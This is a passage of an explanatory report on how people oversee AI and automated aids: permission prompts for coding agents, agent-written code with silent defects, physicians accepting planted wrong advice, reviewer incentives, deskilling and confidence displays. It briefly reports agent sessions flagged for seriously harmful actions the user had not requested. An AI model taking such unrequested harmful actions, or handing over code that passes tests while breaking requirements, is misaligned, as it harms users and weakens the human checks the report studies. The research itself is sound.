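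By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Prompts that appear too often may therefore become less useful, first because people approve them without reading and then because they turn them off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model labelled 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in which the classifier checked actions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs in general.

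### Defects that pass the tests

The testers only had to recognise a command that was plainly dangerous. Programmers who receive finished code from an agent have a harder job, because the code may look right and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic tests before participants could hand it in. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

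In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible defect and one with a silent defect. Code with a visible defect failed the tests and came with a comment explaining the fault. Code with a silent defect passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

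Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, so some now knew that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had failed to fix a defect. In 79% of the cases where they left a silent defect unfixed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence hardly fell in the second round, even though they had seen their earlier results. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

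Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what people did in all 71 cases, which shows where their checks broke down.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
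| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of the code beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. One participant said of the tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own work or write more tests, but did not consider what those tests left out.

The table also helps separate the possible causes of automation bias. Participants had evidence of the defect in front of them in 35 cases and recognised it in 30. Few of the failures in this experiment therefore came from overlooking or discounting contrary evidence. More often, participants never produced the evidence. They had to work out for themselves what to test, whereas Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen.

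A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Another reason to doubt that the effect fades this quickly is that the delayed group's 9% success rate is lower than fading alone would explain. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible one in a round. If a visible failure makes people more careful and the effect then wears off, their success rate should fall back to about that level. The six people in the delayed group may have been weaker programmers or had harder tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty,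 but they call the result suggestive, not conclusive.

Participants caught a larger share of these hidden defects than Anthropic's testers caught of the obviously dangerous commands. One likely reason is that evaluating the code was part of the participants' job, while a permission prompt interrupted the testers' work. Errors were also much more common, since the agent's code was wrong in two tasks out of three. If rarity makes errors harder to catch, programmers whose agent is usually right may catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

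### Experts and wrong advice

Programming skill seems to offer some protection against approving bad work. In the silent-defect experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Radiologists show a similar pattern. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

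| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps in the table combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, so they overstate the harm. But wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than with no recommendations.

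*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether training in the use of AI protects physicians from accepting wrong advice. The 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

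Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

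Those averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for the reasoning score. Physicians could also ignore the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted them, so some of the averages include people who never saw the errors.

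Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results do not show that it was useless. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether physicians with the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone. A model that is wrong in half of all cases would be a poor one, and physicians might learn to distrust it if they used it for longer.

Reviewing a draft may be no easier than weighing a recommendation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, at about the same rate for factual mistakes as for important omissions.

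A later trial tested whether a warning about particular cases would help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models.

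Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings for each case probably contributed more to this gain than the general accuracy figure, which could not show physicians which three recommendations were wrong. However, the trial did not test the two separately. The traffic light is also an automated aid, and if the three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong diagnosis and give physicians another reason to accept it.

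## When a more accurate or more autonomous system makes the team worse

Making a machine more accurate or having it do more of the task leaves people with less to do. They may then get worse at handling the errors that remain, partly because they pay less attention. If this decline outweighs the machine's improvement, the team performs worse. Several researchers argue that this happens, but there is little evidence of an overall loss.

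### The lumberjack effect

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. A hospital system might only draw attention to an abnormal symptom. A more automated one might also combine symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or even give it through an infusion pump.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, expect a higher degree of automation to make routine work go better and take less effort, but to make performance suffer more when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

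Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and others. Few experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions twice, from least to most automated and from worst to best result. They counted results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can run from −1 to +1, and averaged it across experiments.

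| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Situation awareness is knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next.

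The evidence for the drawbacks is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect effects only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for awareness. The rankings also leave out the size of each effect, as does the scoring behind the 70% rule.

The harm from more automation looked much larger in experiments that compared a system that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. One explanation is that people who choose the action themselves keep a better picture of the situation. But only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group.

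More automation can improve a team's overall performance even if it makes performance during failures worse. Suppose it raises routine performance from 80 to 90 points but lowers performance during failures from 70 to 40. The team still does better on average unless the automation fails more than a quarter of the time. If a point lost during a failure matters 100 times as much as a point gained in routine work, the break-even failure rate falls to about 0.3%. Whether more automation makes the team worse therefore depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, and the meta-analysis measured neither.

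### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Neither workload nor performance during failures showed the expected effect.

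Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and their main objection is strong. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. The failures here were in the plant, where a valve would fail to close, while the procedure system kept working. Better support should, if anything, help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures. It had only eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real difference. The study measured awareness by asking crews which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Finally, the operators' own ratings of how much they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

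Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and had more than one experiment to support it. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, listed six experiments in which professionals or military personnel did complex work in simulators. Five measured situation awareness, and none showed it falling as automation increased. Another of their studies, from 2009, used automation that took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power. Experts searching the records identified 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of what the plant was doing, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

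Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degree of automation means much in a real plant. When they tried to rank six realistic scenarios by it, they could justify almost any ranking by changing how they counted the automatic devices and the time each was active. They therefore question, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, why design guidance still relies on "a model of questionable predictive value".

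The nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect, because its automation never failed, but the meta-analysis offers little evidence that the effect occurs among professionals doing complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it does is still an open question. The question is also open for generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and specify it for people with no training.

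### A model in which better aids get less checking

Unlike the argument about autonomy, the argument about accuracy does not require the machine to take over more of the task. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, presents it through a model of a recruiter who decides whether to interview a candidate.

Each candidate is either suitable or unsuitable. A machine gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1, and suitable candidates tend to score higher by an amount that depends on the machine's precision, *a*. The probability density of the score is a·s^(a−1) for suitable candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for unsuitable ones. If *a* is 1, both groups have the same distribution of scores and the machine is useless. As *a* grows, suitable candidates' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable candidates' scores near 0.

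The recruiter uses the score to work out how likely the candidate is to be suitable. If half of all candidates are suitable, Bayes' rule gives:

P(suitable) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can then follow the machine or examine the candidate properly. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. A proper examination always reveals the right answer but takes effort worth *C*, so it yields 1 − *C*. Following the machine takes no effort and yields the probability that its answer is right. The recruiter therefore examines the candidate only when the machine's answer is uncertain enough, which means P(suitable) lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

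When C = 0.2 and a = 2, P(suitable) equals the score, and all scores are equally common. The recruiter examines the 60% of candidates who score between 0.2 and 0.8 and gets them all right. The machine decides the other 40% and gets a tenth of them wrong, so the team is right on 96% of candidates. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| Precision (*a*) | Machine alone | Candidates examined | Recruiter and machine | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
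|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

As the machine improves, the team's accuracy falls and then recovers. It is lowest, at 95.6%, when the machine alone is right about 80% of the time. The machine is then good enough for the recruiter to trust it on many candidates, but it still gets a fair number of them wrong.

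The recruiter's own payoff rises throughout. When precision increases from 1.5 to 2, the recruiter loses 0.026 through extra mistakes but saves 0.060 in effort. The recruiter's choice is sensible, and an employer who weighed effort and mistakes the same way would also prefer the better machine. The employer loses only if mistakes harm it more than they harm the recruiter, or if it gains nothing from the effort saved. Vishnoi (2026) includes this difference in a model of people who check AI output, which measures the value of their work to the institution instead of to them. In that model, a tiny difference in people's ability to check can produce very different behaviour, so the same AI may improve one employee's work and worsen another's.

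The effect of better AI also depends on what workers can do with the effort it saves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who can use that effort to complete more projects. In their model, better AI always raises total output if workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort from each project, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. In Dell'Acqua's model, accuracy falls even though the recruiter judges the machine correctly, because the model does not count anything else the recruiter might do with the saved time.

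Because the model assumes that effort always reveals the right answer, every imperfect machine in the table makes decisions less accurate than having no machine. The same assumption leads to Dell'Acqua's second result, that people who underrate the machine make the team more accurate, since extra checking can only help. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort improved decisions without perfecting them, accuracy would still dip as the machine improved but would end up higher than it began. For example, if the recruiter's examination is right 90% of the time and replaces the machine's answer, the team's accuracy is 90% with a useless machine, 87% at a = 2 and 98% at a = 5.

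### The recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website. Each judged 44 applications for a programming job and had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates qualified. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy.

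One group worked without an aid. The others got recommendations from a program that was right on about 75% of candidates, one that was right on about 85%, or one that always gave the right answer. The instructions included the aid's accuracy. Recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the aid, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

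The results in the table are adjusted for differences between the recruiters. The ten-point score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident correct decision scores highest and a confident mistake lowest.

| Aid | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
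| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better imperfect aid were less accurate than those with the worse one, but the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the ten-point score was of borderline significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a better aid leads to worse decisions, though it does suggest that a much better aid may not improve them.

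The difference in time is clearer. Recruiters with the weaker aid spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. That fits the idea that people work harder with a poor aid, although these recruiters did not open significantly more sections of the applications. The times fit less well with the idea that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when the aid is good, since recruiters with the stronger aid spent about as long on each application as those with no aid.

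Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares the recruiters' accuracy with that of the aids alone, which Dell'Acqua's account largely passes over. The stronger aid alone would have been right on 85% of candidates, but recruiters who had it were right on 74%. Recruiters with the weaker aid were about as accurate as that aid alone, so their extra time added almost nothing. On these figures, the 85% aid alone would have been more accurate than every group except the one whose aid was always right, which it would have matched. Collins concludes that the recruiters did not defer to the aid enough, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

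This also makes the model a poor explanation of the results. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, but real recruiters without an aid were right on only 72% of candidates. If effort brought people only to 72%, the same model would predict at least 85% accuracy with the stronger aid and at most 80% with the weaker one, however burdensome the effort was. Recruiters rejected the stronger aid's advice on 26% of candidates, although it was wrong on only 15%, and they would have earned larger bonuses by copying it. The main problem was that they relied on the aid too little, which cannot happen in the model because it assumes people rely on a machine exactly as much as suits them.

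The 53% in the table is also puzzling. People who ignored the weaker aid and were right on 75% of candidates would still agree with it about 63% of the time by coincidence, unless they and the aid tended to make mistakes on different candidates. Dell'Acqua may have counted something narrower than agreement, or recruiters may have deliberately gone against an aid they thought was poor.

Collins also objects to the instructions, which described one group's aid as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other's as performing "well" with "some mistakes". The percentages differed too, but Collins suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%. If the words caused the difference in behaviour, an employer could keep the better aid and describe it more cautiously. An experiment that paired each description with each aid would settle this. Collins expects the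 difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to remain.

Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker aid mainly helped experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. The aid that was always right helped experienced recruiters less, raising their accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 for the less experienced. Both differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, experienced people may be more inclined to use their own judgement, which helps with a poor aid but hurts with a perfect one.

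### Paying people to stay alert

Paying people to check a machine may cost an employer more as the machine improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

The difficulty arises when the employer cannot see how much effort people put into checking and can pay only for correct results. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for every correct output and loses $1,000 for every mistake that gets through. Checking an output always catches a mistake, but it takes effort that the worker values at 50 cents. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who never checks still earns the bonus on 90% of outputs. Checking therefore adds only a tenth of a bonus per output on average, so the bonus must be at least $5 to make the effort worthwhile.

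| AI's error rate | Average saving to the employer from a check | Bonus needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $5 |
| 1% | $10 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $1 | $500 |

In every row, a check saves the employer more than the 50 cents of effort it takes. But once the error rate falls to 1%, persuading someone to make the check costs more than the check saves. An employer may then sensibly accept the occasional mistake, delay adopting the AI, or choose a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged. Wharton also mentions the better option of AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

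*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the payment needed to maintain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes that reward accuracy have the same problem, although the minimum payment proved for them grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

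Both results assume that pay cannot fall below zero. An employer who could fine the worker $50 for each mistake that got through, instead of paying $50 for each correct output, would create the same incentive at the 1% error rate for little more than the cost of the effort. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence may work similarly. The models also leave out pride in doing the work well.

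Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes in the AI's output. If the employer plants them in a random 5% of outputs and pays the worker $10 for each planted mistake corrected, checking an output is worth 50 cents on average, no matter how rarely the AI errs on its own. This works only if workers cannot tell the planted mistakes from ordinary output.

A lower error rate may not mean fewer mistakes, because people tend to use a better machine more. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that the number of mistakes that get through is the number of outputs times the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If an office cuts its AI's error rate from 2% to 1% but goes from 1,000 outputs a month to 3,000, the AI makes 30 errors a month instead of 20. The same reviewers would also have a third as much time for each output and would probably miss a larger share of the errors.

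### Losing the skill to work without the machine

People who let a machine do a task may get worse at doing it themselves, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this decline among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. One aim of the examination is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

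Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients at four centres in Poland whose examinations did not use AI. They compared the three months before the centres introduced an AI program with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, reported in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists*). The drop remained significant after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex.

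If the doctors lost skill, they did so within a few months, which seems fast for experienced professionals. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they had come to expect the program to point things out. A change in habits would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The study was also observational, so something other than the program may have changed. The detection rate when doctors did use the AI is one reason for caution. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* reports it as 25.3%, slightly lower than the rate before the AI arrived, though the gap could easily be chance. The program might have made up for only part of the doctors' decline. More simply, the later patients might have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors might have been busier.

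In earlier trials, doctors found more adenomas with AI than without it. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests that regular use of AI may already have made those doctors worse at unaided examinations. If the decline is real, the trials may have overstated the benefit of AI compared with doctors who had never used it.

Skill loss would make a better machine harmful mainly when people have to work without it, or have to catch its mistakes. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which a more accurate AI also makes skill harder to preserve. People gain skill from cases that they work on themselves and the AI gets wrong, and they lose skill on cases they leave to it. The share of cases they must work on to keep their skill constant is then:

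share = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, the share is 91% when the AI errs in 10% of cases and 99% when it errs in 1%. In radiology, where the AI is good, the share under the model is more than nine cases in ten, so a hospital that followed this advice would get little use from its AI.

These high figures come from the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. *The Institutional Window* also shows that if people learn something from checking correct answers, better AI still raises the required share unless they learn as much from those answers as from failures. But if a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, the better AI in the example raises the share only from 65% to 66%. How much a more accurate AI endangers skill therefore depends on how much people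 learn from checking correct answers. The colonoscopy study cannot settle this because it did not vary the AI's accuracy.

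## What keeps reliance in line with reliability

Making people warier of a machine improves their decisions only if they reject more of its bad advice without rejecting too much of the good. In the earlier example of the hotel reviews, a person switched to the model's right answer on 12 reviews and to its wrong answer on three, which left them 69% accurate. A warning label that cut all switching by a third would prevent one of the wrong switches but also four of the right ones, and accuracy would fall to 66%. A remedy that prevented only the one wrong switch would raise accuracy to 70%.

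Many remedies fail to keep reliance in line with reliability. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that a remedy improved appropriate reliance, five found that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. Designers can tell users how reliable the automation is, let them see it fail, or change how users reach each decision.

### A signal for each case

An overall accuracy figure helps people decide whether to use an aid, but not which of its answers to reject. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors each fly 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an aid that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates on its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused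 by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it did not work.

Suppose an aid is right on 80% of cases and a person on 75%. If the person knows only these averages and cannot tell good advice from bad, they do best to follow the aid every time. If the aid marks half of its answers as confident, the person can follow those and use their own judgement on the rest.

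| | Aid's accuracy when confident / unsure | Person's accuracy on the same cases | Accuracy when following only confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal, different cases are hard for each | 95% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 85% |
| Good signal, same cases are hard for both | 95% / 65% | 85% / 65% | 80% |
| Signal unrelated to correctness | 80% / 80% | 75% / 75% | 77.5% |

The signal raises accuracy only in the first row. In the second, accuracy doesn't improve because the person takes over exactly the cases they find hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened. People accepted an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but decided no better because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. In the third row, the signal does harm because it leads the person to discard advice that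 was as good as the rest. If an overconfident aid marked every answer as confident, the person would follow all of its errors and have less reason to check any of them.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Likelihood alarms apply this idea to warnings. They have several levels instead of one, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a likely one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested these alarms with people who did a tracking task while judging whether numbers on a display came from a signal. The alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the two tasks, without necessarily demanding more attention.

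*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 students did subtraction problems while the alarm checked containers of the finished product. They had five seconds to decide, from the alarm alone, whether to repair a container. All three alarms had the same sensitivity and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

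| Alarm | Colour of alert | Alerts | Share that were true | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students could not tell which alerts of a given colour were true, so these counts imply about 22 unnecessary repairs and 13 ignored faults with the ordinary alarm. The figures are about 10 and 12 with two levels, and 9 and 9 with three. In Wiczorek and colleagues' own results, students also made significantly fewer wrong decisions with each added level, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faults, although a missed fault is usually the more dangerous error.

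The third level may have helped by making the right choice more obvious. Students lost two points for either kind of error, so they should have acted only on alerts that were more likely to be true than false. With either graded alarm, that meant repairing after red alerts but not yellow ones, which would have produced about 17 errors. Students with three levels made about 18, while those with two levels made about 22 because they acted on some yellow alerts. Students with the ordinary alarm would have made fewer errors by ignoring it (29 instead of 35).

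Wiczorek and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that students treated yellow as if it were green. If so, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might work as well as the three-level one.

Graded alarms can also leave people freer to do other work. In Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), people trusted a graded alarm more than an ordinary one and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. They acted on 99% of its red alerts and 31% of its warnings, compared with about 70% of the ordinary alarms. When people could check alerts against the underlying data, they made better decisions with both alarms. Checking made them worse at the second task only with the ordinary alarm, probably because the graded alarm's colours showed them which alerts to check.

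Other experiments found no such benefit. Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did no better with three levels of traffic alert than with two. In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, students searching baggage images with a 90% reliable aid did worse with graded messages than with a plain "Danger" or "Safe". Their sensitivity with the graded messages was 1.87, lower than the aid's own 2.56.

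Only about 16 images in 100 had a hedged message, such as "Possible safe". If students had tossed a coin on those and followed the aid on the rest, their sensitivity would still have been about 2.4. They evidently overruled some of the confident messages too, as if doubting a few answers had made them doubt the others. However, Zhou tested only six people at each level of reliability, so the result needs to be replicated.

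### Confidence from language models

A chatbot can attach a confidence level to every answer, but people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

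In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answers to questions about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various displays of confidence or sources. The displays had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a similar finding by Rechkemmer and Yin, that an AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. Confidence displays therefore matter most to people who get no feedback, who are also the least able to discover when the displays are misleading.

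More detailed displays do not necessarily help. In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could also search the web or open links. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

| Display | Effect, compared with no display |
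|---|---|
| One bar for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement with the model |
| A diagram of the model's claim with a score for each argument for and against | Less confidence in their own answers, no more agreement, less checking elsewhere |
| Red shading on individual words | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading may have backfired because unshaded text looked verified. Each word's shading depended on the probability the model assigned it, which can be low simply because several other words would have fitted. People seem to have relied on the diagram instead of outside evidence, although all its scores came from the model itself.

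Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used current uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident when an answer is wrong. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of current uncertainty displays, not the effect a well-calibrated one could have. The questions may also have been too hard for people to correct the model's answers even when they doubted them, as in the second row of the worked example.

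The way a model words its doubt also affects reliance. In an experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it began with "I'm not sure, but...", while the more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. But hedging can make people reject good answers too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

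By contrast, the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did better with a package of cues that included traffic lights. Other language models supplied the lights, which could therefore flag errors even in answers that ChatGPT had worded confidently. The trial's design favoured this approach, because Qazi and colleagues had inserted the errors themselves, and the other models were less likely to share those errors than to share ChatGPT's own mistakes.

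### Training that includes errors

Seeing automation fail has more effect than hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

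The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group, and these students learned of both misses from feedback. For the other group, it worked perfectly. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Saw misses in training | Only heard the warning |
|---|---|---|
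| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Students who had only heard the warning caught up after one real failure. The training therefore mainly protected people against the first failure, which is valuable if that failure could kill someone. But the results cover only 23 students, and the test took place on the same day as the training, so it does not show how long the protection lasts.

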